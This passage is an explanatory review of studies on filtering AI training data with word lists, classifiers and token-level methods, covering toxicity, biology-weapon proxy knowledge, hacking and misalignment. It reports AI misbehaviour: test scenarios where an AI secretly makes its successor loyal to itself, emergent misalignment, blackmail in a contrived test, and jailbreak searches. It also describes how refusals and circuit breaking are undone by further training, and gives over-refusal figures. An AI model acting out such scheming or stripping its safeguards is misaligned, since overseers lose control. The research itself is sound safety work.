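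The researchers measured toxic output by having each model continue short prompts. To measure recognition of toxic text, they trained each model further on labeled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested how well it separated toxic from harmless examples. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Corpus and filter | Data removed | Toxic output | Recognition |
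|---|---|---|---|
| C4, classifier at 0.95 | 2.3% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| C4, classifier at 0.9 | 5.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| C4, classifier at 0.7 | 14.2% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| C4, classifier at 0.5 | 24.2% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| C4, classifier at 0.3 | 39.2% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4, word list | 21.4% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| C4, least toxic text removed | 7.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Pile, classifier at 0.5 | 19.3% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
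| Pile, word list | 29.3% | −28.0% | −1.6% |

In both corpora, the word list cut toxic output by about a quarter, but it had to remove about one and a half times as much text as the classifier to achieve a similar reduction. However, the comparison favors the classifier because Perspective both filtered the data and scored the output. A model trained on text that Perspective rates as less toxic will tend to produce text that Perspective also rates as less toxic.

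Removing toxic text before training makes a model produce less of it but also makes the model worse at recognising it, though usually only slightly. Filtering C4 with the word list reduced recognition by less than 2%. The loss was substantial only at the strictest cut-off, and mostly on two test sets that people had written to fool hate-speech detectors. On the harder of these, the model's score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers trained only one model per filter, so differences of a few tenths of a percent may be noise.

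Removing the least toxic text instead improved models' recognition of toxic text and increased their toxic output. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that developers building a moderation model deliberately keep extra toxic text. More generally, they suggest pretraining should favour recognition, because later training can reduce toxic output.

Filtering also lowered accuracy on tasks unrelated to toxicity, with a 2% drop on a collection of question-answering tests when the classifier's threshold was 0.5. Having less training data may explain part of this drop, but not all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised accuracy by 1.7%. Books were the most toxic and most sexually explicit part of the Pile, but they also rated highly for quality. Removing them altogether reduced toxic output by 6.2%, but also reduced question-answering accuracy by 2.7%. A filter that kept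 only pages resembling Wikipedia and books raised toxic output by 7 to 11%, which fits what Stranisci and Hardmeier found when they ran a similar filter on web pages.

Ngo and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, tested how filtering training text with a word list affects a model's general language ability. They used LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. A model with 355 million parameters scored 68.0% when trained on unfiltered text and 62.2% when trained on filtered text. Filtering lowered the model's maximum toxicity score only from 0.93 to 0.88.

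They then added a filter that uses a language model to calculate how likely a document is to be followed by a sentence such as "Antifa is anti-American", and removes the document if the probability is high. Human judges found that only 9.4% of the documents it selected were harmful, so this filter also overblocked heavily. Yet with both filters, maximum toxicity fell to 0.78 and the LAMBADA score recovered to 67.5%.

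The recovery is hard to explain if the word list caused the drop, because the added filter could only remove more text. All five models that Ngo and colleagues trained from scratch on text that had passed both filters scored at least 67%. The single model trained with the word list alone may therefore have scored low partly because of chance variation in its training run. But in a pair of smaller models, with 128 million parameters each, the one trained on word-filtered text scored 46.2% and the other 49.0%, and the gap remained when the researchers dropped test passages containing listed words. The list probably does some damage to general ability, but less than the six-point drop suggests.

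### Putting toxic text back

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned more about toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. Their argument concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, their directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call a concept's largest overlap with any other its entanglement:

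entanglement of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the concepts' directions, each of length 1. Zero means no overlap and 1 means that two concepts share a line. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept also disturbs whatever overlaps with it. In tiny models trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept was more entangled than common ones, and its entanglement fell as its share of the training data grew.

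To test the idea on language, the researchers trained models with one billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, training two models at each step. They checked how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the models' internal activity. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none. But the model trained with 4chan data also had more components that detected toxicity especially well, and those are the useful ones for steering.

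Steering here means shifting the activity of 30 such components away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how much steering damages the model.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
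| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering applied to both, it was less toxic, and its loss was almost the same. The steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and became more toxic again at higher shares.

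The advantage depends on the test. Medium steering damaged the 4chan model about as much as strong steering damaged the C4 model, so those two rows are a fair comparison. On ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target minorities, the 4chan model scored 8.2 and the C4 model 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model had no advantage, scoring 14.3 to the C4 model's 13.3.

How much the 4chan data helps also depends on the method of correction. It made little difference when the model was trained on example answers, where the ToxiGen score was 37.6 with the data and 39.3 without. It helped much more with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowering the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.7 to 13.0. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. The search succeeded on 46% of 200 requests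 for the strongly steered C4 model and 38.5% for the strongly steered 4chan model. With only 200 requests, that difference could be due to chance.

These results do not imply that developers should restore everything a word list removes, because 4chan posts poorly represent the medical and legal pages that such lists also remove.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep what is useful in harmful text without its wording. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and used classifiers to score each training text for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote texts scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks or history involved. In one example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For texts scored 4 or 5, the language model wrote dialogues in which someone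 refuses a related request, then turned the dialogues into educational articles about why the request was wrong.

The researchers then gave all the models safety training, after which the standard model complied with almost no harmful requests. To see whether this would last, they trained the models further on school mathematics and tested them again. The table shows how often the models complied in the second test.

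| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten texts added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse at retaining its refusals. Maini and colleagues conclude that the model never learned how to respond to unsafe material. That is plausible, but a five-point difference does not establish it. The filter also excluded even mildly sensitive text.

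Another version labeled harmful text instead of hiding it, by inserting a special warning token at random points in unsafe passages during pretraining. When the finished model generated text, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. This lowered the success rate to about 8%. Adding the token only during later training left the rate at about 30%, so the model needed to learn the association early.

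Rewriting toxic text instead of removing it also has drawbacks. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method for rewriting toxic passages across a corpus before training. Models trained on the rewritten corpus were much less toxic and performed about as well on other tasks, but the text they generated was slightly worse, and the rewriting sometimes removed sarcasm or emotional force. A corpus rewritten this way could keep the subject of someone's writing but lose its tone.

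Filtering has a similar limit in image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained without any images judged unsafe still produced unsafe ones, apparently by combining elements of safe images. In one set of models, further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model with the cleanest original training data, a larger increase than in models that had seen some unsafe images.

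### Does a model need to know bad language?

The experiments support the claim that some exposure to toxic text helps a model moderate or refuse it. This is weaker than a common objection to removing such text, which is that a model must know bad language to do either.

Keeping toxic text in the training data gives a consistent but small benefit for moderation. Welbl and colleagues found that the score of a toxicity classifier built on their model's internal activity fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after the strictest filtering. Longpre and colleagues found a loss of less than 2% after filtering with the word list. Their filtered models could still learn to recognise most toxic text from labeled examples, which a company building a moderation tool would normally provide.

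The evidence does not show that a model needs to read abuse in its original form to learn to refuse. The large improvements in *Safety Pretraining* came from rewritten texts and examples of refusal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies what models learn from writing about AI, similarly suggests combining rewritten bad examples with additional good ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing medical text did not make it harder to teach a model to refuse medical questions, so the objection also fails for at least one subject other than toxicity.

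Medicine and toxicity may differ because medicine is a subject, while toxicity is a way of writing about any subject. A model can refuse every medical question by recognising the topic, but it has to distinguish abuse from discussion of abuse if it is to refuse only the abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a related pattern in which filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it targets broad areas of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours.

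The strongest evidence for including raw toxic text in training is the steering experiment by Li and colleagues, but it used models with one billion parameters and at most 26 billion tokens of training text. They advise developers to find the right amount by experiment, since 10% toxic text may not be best for other models. All the language models in these experiments whose size is relevant here had fewer than two billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. If a larger model were trained on more text, the same small percentage of toxic text would contain many more examples, so the model might not need extra ones.

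Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other not-safe-for-work content from a language model's pretraining corpus. The developers then trained a separate copy of the model on safety principles and used it as one of two teachers for the final model, so they did not rely on filtering alone to determine how it would respond to harmful requests.

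## A blocklist of biology terms tested against a classifier

Developers use toxicity filters to change how a model writes, but they may also want to keep certain facts out of a model, such as how to make a biological weapon. Few documents contain such specialised facts, so removing those documents from the training data might be enough. *Deep Ignorance* is the most direct test of whether a word list can find those documents and what a classifier adds. The researchers, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained similar language models on unfiltered text, on text filtered with a list, and on text filtered with a list and a classifier.

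They had open-weight models in mind. Anyone can download and alter such a model, so its developer can't screen users' prompts, and users can undo its refusals with a little further training. Teaching the model knowledge it never acquired is harder than undoing its refusals.

Instead of dangerous knowledge, the experiments used what the researchers call proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. It came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The set comes with 24,453 scientific papers containing proxy knowledge (the target papers) and 66,360 papers on general biology.

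### Making the list

The researchers gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it to extract scientific keywords unlikely to appear in general text. They then showed the model each keyword on its own and asked whether the keyword was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they dropped any keyword that had less than 40% of its occurrences in target papers, which left 6,178 terms.

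The 40% limit is lenient because a term could pass even if most of its occurrences were in general biology papers. A published sample of the list includes many terms for ordinary laboratory materials and methods. To reduce false alarms, the filter ignores documents with fewer than two listed terms, but an ordinary biology paper can easily contain two.

The researchers built two filters from the list. The stricter one removes every document with two matches. The other sends these documents to a classifier, which the researchers made by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labeled documents. The classifier reads a long document in pieces, and the filter removes the document if any piece scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a piece only has to look about 1% likely to contain proxy knowledge.

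The blocklist cleared 91.58% of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, so the classifier processed only the other 8.42%. Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

### Counting the false alarms

The researchers tested the list on labeled documents they had not used to make it. The first test set contained papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. The second also included web pages.

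| Test set | Target documents | Other documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, with web pages | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The number of false alarms in the second set follows from these figures:

target documents flagged = 0.9821 × 10,809 ≈ 10,616

all documents flagged = 10,616 / 0.4402 ≈ 24,115

false alarms = 24,115 − 10,616 ≈ 13,500

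The list therefore flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 documents without proxy knowledge, or 69%. The same calculation for the first set gives about 6,900 false alarms among 12,884 documents, or 53%.

The 69% figure does not apply to the whole web, because the researchers took the web pages without proxy knowledge from those the list had already flagged. The second set contained 6,637 of these pages, and adding the web pages produced about 6,600 more false alarms, so the list must have flagged practically all of them. In the pretraining corpus, the list flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so it can't have flagged much more than 8% of the harmless ones.

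Llama 3.3 labeled about 75,000 flagged web pages for training and testing the classifier. It classified about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge, which gives a rough estimate of the list's precision on the web. If those pages were typical and the labels correct, the list flagged about 7.5% of harmless documents, and about 30 million of the 34.5 million pretraining documents it removed when used alone were harmless. The researchers did not measure precision on the training corpus, but they write that their filters probably have high false positive rates.

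The recall figure has a similar limitation. Every web page in the test had already matched the list, so the test could not reveal pages the list misses. The figure shows that terms taken from some of the target papers catch nearly all the others in the same collection. A forum post that explained the same facts in everyday words might contain no listed term. The rewritten papers test this only weakly because, for example, the instructions for the lectures required keeping all technical terminology.

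### What the trained models knew

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture, about 23% of it from academic papers. They call this second stage annealing, and they could filter it differently from the first.

The researchers had to prevent the models from scoring well by guessing. Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never saw the options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer after the question and counted the most probable as its choice. The proxy-knowledge score below is the average of the two versions,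 and random guessing would give 25%. The general-knowledge score is the average of four other tests.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Proxy knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 31.0% | 56.2% |

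The list alone removed two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Using the classifier at both stages removed slightly less, about 62%, and gave a general-knowledge score 1.8 points higher than the list alone did.

Both differences are small, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination. Most of the 1.8 points comes from LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word. The model filtered with the list alone scored 47.3% on it, and the one filtered with the classifier at both stages scored 51.8%. LAMBADA scores seem unstable, since *Deep Ignorance* gives the unfiltered model 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the classifier-filtered model scored only 0.7 points higher.

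The classifier seems to have helped mainly in the annealing stage. Using it there raised the general knowledge score by 2.4 points when the pretraining filter was the list alone, and by 1.2 points when that filter included the classifier. Using it in pretraining either raised the score by 0.7 points or lowered it by 0.5, depending on the annealing filter. This makes sense if the list's worst errors are on academic papers, which were much more common in the annealing data.

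In annealing, the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. For the model with the highest general-knowledge score, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Some of the benefit may therefore come from these replacements. But choosing them required telling harmless flagged documents from harmful ones, which the list could not do.

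The classifier also made obvious mistakes. Even after its review, the filter removed documents such as a news report on oil prices that mentioned Covid, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled in the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The very low cut-off is probably one reason. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

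In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI writes that its researchers were surprised by how little harm removing about 10% of the data did, and that they now consider removing too little the more common problem. That is a fair reading of these scores, but the tests could miss some kinds of damage. For example, a model that knew less about oil prices during the pandemic would probably have scored the same.

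### Further training and information in the prompt

The researchers trained the finished models on the target papers to see whether a user could restore the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, the filtered models had learned some proxy knowledge but still scored below the original unfiltered model.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. On ordinary questions, circuit breaking suppressed proxy knowledge about as well as filtering did. But its effect soon disappeared under further training, even on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Training on those articles did not raise the filtered models' scores.

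The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could easily train for longer. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. They describe their models as resistant to tampering rather than immune, and expect that the models would learn the subject from enough good text.

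Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of target papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with the abstracts in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore answer questions about facts it had never learned. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

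The researchers point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool may not need the model. They also see a possible use for this weakness when a model stays on the developer's own servers. The developer could keep sensitive biology information in a separate database and connect it to the model only for trusted users.

### Anthropic's comparison of detection methods

Chen and colleagues also published their experiment on weapons-related text in August 2025. Besides measuring the density of listed names, they tried:

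- a small language model trained on labeled examples
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content
- a second prompt emphasising a different aspect of weapons knowledge
- a comparison of how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text predict a document
- FastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of words.

They had no labeled documents, so they generated some. For harmful documents, they had a version of Claude that does not refuse requests answer WMDP questions. For harmless ones, they used Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They scored each method except the list of names, which they had designed to catch only part of the harmful text. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

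F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small trained classifier at 0.94. The biology list in *Deep Ignorance* scored 0.73 on papers and 0.61 with web pages added, but it was tested on different documents.

Chen and colleagues then filtered pretraining data in three ways: with the trained classifier alone, with the list of names added, and with the prompted classifier added. Adding the names gave no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse, and the resulting models scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents. They also suspect that a written prompt can't distinguish harmful from harmless text as well as labeled examples can.

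With the trained classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on the other tests. The biology list in *Deep Ignorance* removed two-thirds, but this does not show that the list is a better filter, because the models and subjects were different and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off that spared useful knowledge.

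In both experiments, scores on labeled documents poorly predicted how a filter would affect a model. The biology list had low precision, but the model trained on data it filtered had nearly as much general knowledge as the one trained on data filtered by the classifier. Anthropic's highest-scoring detector made its filter less effective. A developer choosing between a list and a classifier may have to train small models on data filtered by each to see which works better.

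### Removing words instead of documents

All of these filters discard a whole document even if only one sentence is a problem. They can also miss fragments of unwanted material that a model can learn from in documents that pass. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens and kept the rest of each document in the training data.

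The paper tested two ways of filtering unwanted tokens during training. In loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each unwanted token with a blank placeholder, which hides the information completely but interrupts the text. The experiments tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

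Deleting listed words would not be enough. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Whether "virus" is a medical word also depends on whether the text is about disease or computers.

To label tokens in context, the researchers used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. They found 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. This took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token.

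When token filtering and document filtering made models with 521 million parameters equally bad at predicting medical text, token filtering did less damage to their prediction of biology text. This advantage was larger in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with document filtering.

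With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other sciences or the humanities. Token filtering was also harder to undo with further training than document filtering. To recover its lost ability on medical text, the model with token removal needed about 13 times as much text as a model that had been through unlearning, a method of suppressing knowledge after pretraining. The model trained with document filtering needed about 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model.

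Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions while answering other requests. The model trained with token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered other requests, but the model trained with document filtering refused other requests almost as often as health questions. Their finding that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject missing from its training data therefore holds for token filtering but not for document filtering.

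Token filtering could remove the references to the virus from a document like the oil-price report and keep the rest. But it needs a classifier that can label individual tokens, and Rathi and Radford tested the method only on small models and one subject, medicine. Labelling errors made filtering less effective, but a poor classifier could still filter well with enough training computation if the researchers lowered its cut-off to remove more text.

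### The cost to legitimate biology

The main objection to broad filters is that they remove knowledge doctors and biologists need. The same facts about how a virus spreads can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. A filter narrow enough to keep most of biology may leave a capable model with enough background to work out what was removed, or to understand it if it finds it with a search tool.

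The general-knowledge scores in *Deep Ignorance* can't show whether a leading model trained on filtered text would be less useful to a working virologist. The scores come from standard tests, and the models tested were weaker than other open models of similar size.

One reply is to filter a much narrower range of material. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides risky and related biology into three tiers. The highest covers topics such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or evading the checks that companies make before synthesising DNA. The middle tier covers research with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as general methods for engineering viruses. The lowest contains harmless biology, including basic facts about risky subjects. The paper recommends removing only the highest tier from pretraining data and making the middle tier available to verified scientists.

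A list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* could not separate texts along these boundaries, because a paper on vaccines and a plan for misusing a virus may share most of their technical terms. Marshall and colleagues wrote some of their test questions without naming any organism, so that a model could not recognise the risk from a name. A classifier could learn the boundaries from examples, but experts would need to label the examples.

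Leaving the knowledge in and training the model to refuse can also hinder biologists. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models 398 questions from the two riskier tiers and 144 from the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions but also 23.7% of the harmless ones, mostly those close to the boundary. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the risky questions. Greater strictness did not always lead to over-refusal. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones.

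The best open-weight model in the comparison refused 47.1% of the risky questions, and users can remove even those refusals with further training. This strengthens the case for filtering the training data of open-weight models, but filtering also makes it harder to give scientists access to the removed knowledge. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could train a second copy on the removed text and offer it only to registered biologists, but anyone could use that copy if the company published it.

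### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering aimed at hacking, rather than biology, to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the task environments used to train the model, while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

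*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also put it below DeepSeek's rival open model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so Moonshot met its aim on this test. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro is also an upgraded version of K3, so it may have retained hacking knowledge from K3's original training.

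Neither Baptista nor Constantin reports how Moonshot selected the material to remove. The company may have used a word list, a classifier or both, so its results are evidence about the effects of removing hacking data from training, but not about how well a blocklist can find that data.

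## Word filters meant to keep misaligned behaviour out of training data

Developers may also want to remove text that could teach a model to behave badly, for instance by deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend. The filter must then target a tendency that can show in an answer on any subject, which makes a word list hard to write. The biology list in *Deep Ignorance* relied on technical terms that papers on viruses share, but a dishonest answer uses the same vocabulary as an honest one.

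A text can also change a model's disposition without showing any bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow set of examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced this effect with incorrect advice, but also with harmless or unrelated data. Someone compiling a blocklist could hardly guess which harmless texts would have this effect and need to be excluded.

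*Alignment Pretraining* gets around this by blocking a subject, writing about AI, instead of the behaviour itself.

### A list of AI terms

The researchers, led by the group Geodesic Research, wanted to test a hypothesis they call self-fulfilling misalignment. After pretraining, developers tell a language model to act as an AI assistant. The text about AI systems in its pretraining data may then shape how it acts. If much of that text is about murderous computers in films or deceptive models in research papers, the model may behave in similar ways.

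To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without most of the writing about AI. They made the blocklist by hand, choosing 685 terms in nine categories that tend to occur in discussions of misbehaving AI, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The filter removes any document that contains at least one of 221 terms, which include fictional machines ("Skynet"), AI companies ("OpenAI") and technical vocabulary ("LLM", "transformer"). The other 464 terms form two groups, and the filter removes a document only if it contains a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from the second group, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

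Requiring one word from each group should spare harmless pages about robots, but the two words can be anywhere in the document. The second group includes "goals", so a report on a robot football match would probably trigger the filter. "Transformer" can also mean a piece of electrical equipment, so a page about power grids could trigger it too.

The researchers labelled 529 documents, 230 of them about AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. They designed the list to flag all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the higher-quality text used in the last stage.

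Full recall on those 230 documents is weak evidence about recall on the rest of the web. The researchers chose the terms to match these documents, and they had found many of the documents by searching for science-fiction terms. Even in a fresh random sample of 230, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.3%.

The blocklist's precision was not measured, but it must be low unless a large share of the web portrays AI badly. If 1% of the corpus did, about nine-tenths of the text the list removed would not portray AI that way. Much of the flagged text was about science, software, ecology, the military or government. The removed documents included a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, and a podcast transcript that combined a remark about war between intelligent species with an advertisement for a networking course.

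The researchers accepted such losses to learn whether writing about AI matters at all, and they consider the list unsuitable for a commercial model. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents. After later training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

### Filtering compared with adding good examples

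The researchers tested the models on 4,174 invented situations, each with an aligned and a misaligned course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. They based 2,671 of the situations on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest on textbook chapters.

The researchers also trained models on extra documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faces a situation like those in the article questions. In one set of documents the AI chooses the misaligned action, and in the other it chooses the aligned one. Each set made up about 1% of the training data. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

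The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives this rate after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Filtered with the list | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
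| Unfiltered, aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Filtered, aligned examples added | 4% | 4% | 11% |

Filtering alone made the models choose the misaligned action less often, which supports the hypothesis, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which may have raised its score. They also trained only one model on each mixture.

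Adding aligned examples worked much better than filtering, and it worked on the textbook questions too. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. They mention an AI and use words such as "deceives", so the blocklist would probably have removed them from an ordinary corpus along with discussions of AI deceiving people.

The researchers also tried fiction as a source of good examples, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, but it helped far less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. One possible reason is that most of a novel's text is not about such choices.

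### What survived later training

Later training reduced the benefit of the blocklist. Before that training, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 14 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one on the article questions. Afterwards, the gap was 4 to 10 points, depending on the instructions before the question. The benefit of the aligned examples persisted more, and filtering added almost nothing when the data included them.

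The model trained with misaligned examples improved most. Later training cut the rate at which it chose the misaligned action from 51% to 27%, below the unfiltered model's rate. Li and colleagues similarly found that exposure to toxic text can make a model easier to correct. But the timing of the examples seems to matter as much as their presence. When the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action 47% of the time after later training.

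The researchers then trained the finished models on quiz questions and Python code, and the differences remained. But training on bad medical, financial or sports advice caused emergent misalignment in all the models they tested, whatever their pretraining text. Neither the blocklist nor the aligned examples gave consistent protection.

### Removing examples of a behaviour

A developer could instead remove examples of the unwanted behaviour from the later stage of training, in which a model learns from sample answers. The dataset for this stage is much smaller, so a language model can read every document in it. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried this on seven habits of the open model OLMo 3, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training documents by how much each seemed to encourage a habit,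 removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again.

For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this filtering generally worked no better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top-ranked 10% of documents did not make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold formatting either.

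The ranking methods did work on an easier problem. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, a language model picked out 97% of the bad advice. Removing what it picked lowered the rate of emergent misalignment from 18.7% to zero. Filtering worked there because the behaviour came from one recognisable kind of document. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits belong to an assistant character the model had learned earlier, and that almost any training on assistant answers brings it out. For example, training on coding problems alone made the model present both sides of political questions.

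Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports a similar result for Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026. The researchers trained it on 10,000 answers written by a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they dropped the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date, the doubts barely changed. When they kept those prompts but replaced the answers with ones from unrelated models, the doubts disappeared. They saw the same pattern with blackmail in a contrived test, where the prompts that mattered involved role-play. Which model wrote the answers therefore mattered more than whether the obvious examples were removed.

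### Traits passed on through numbers

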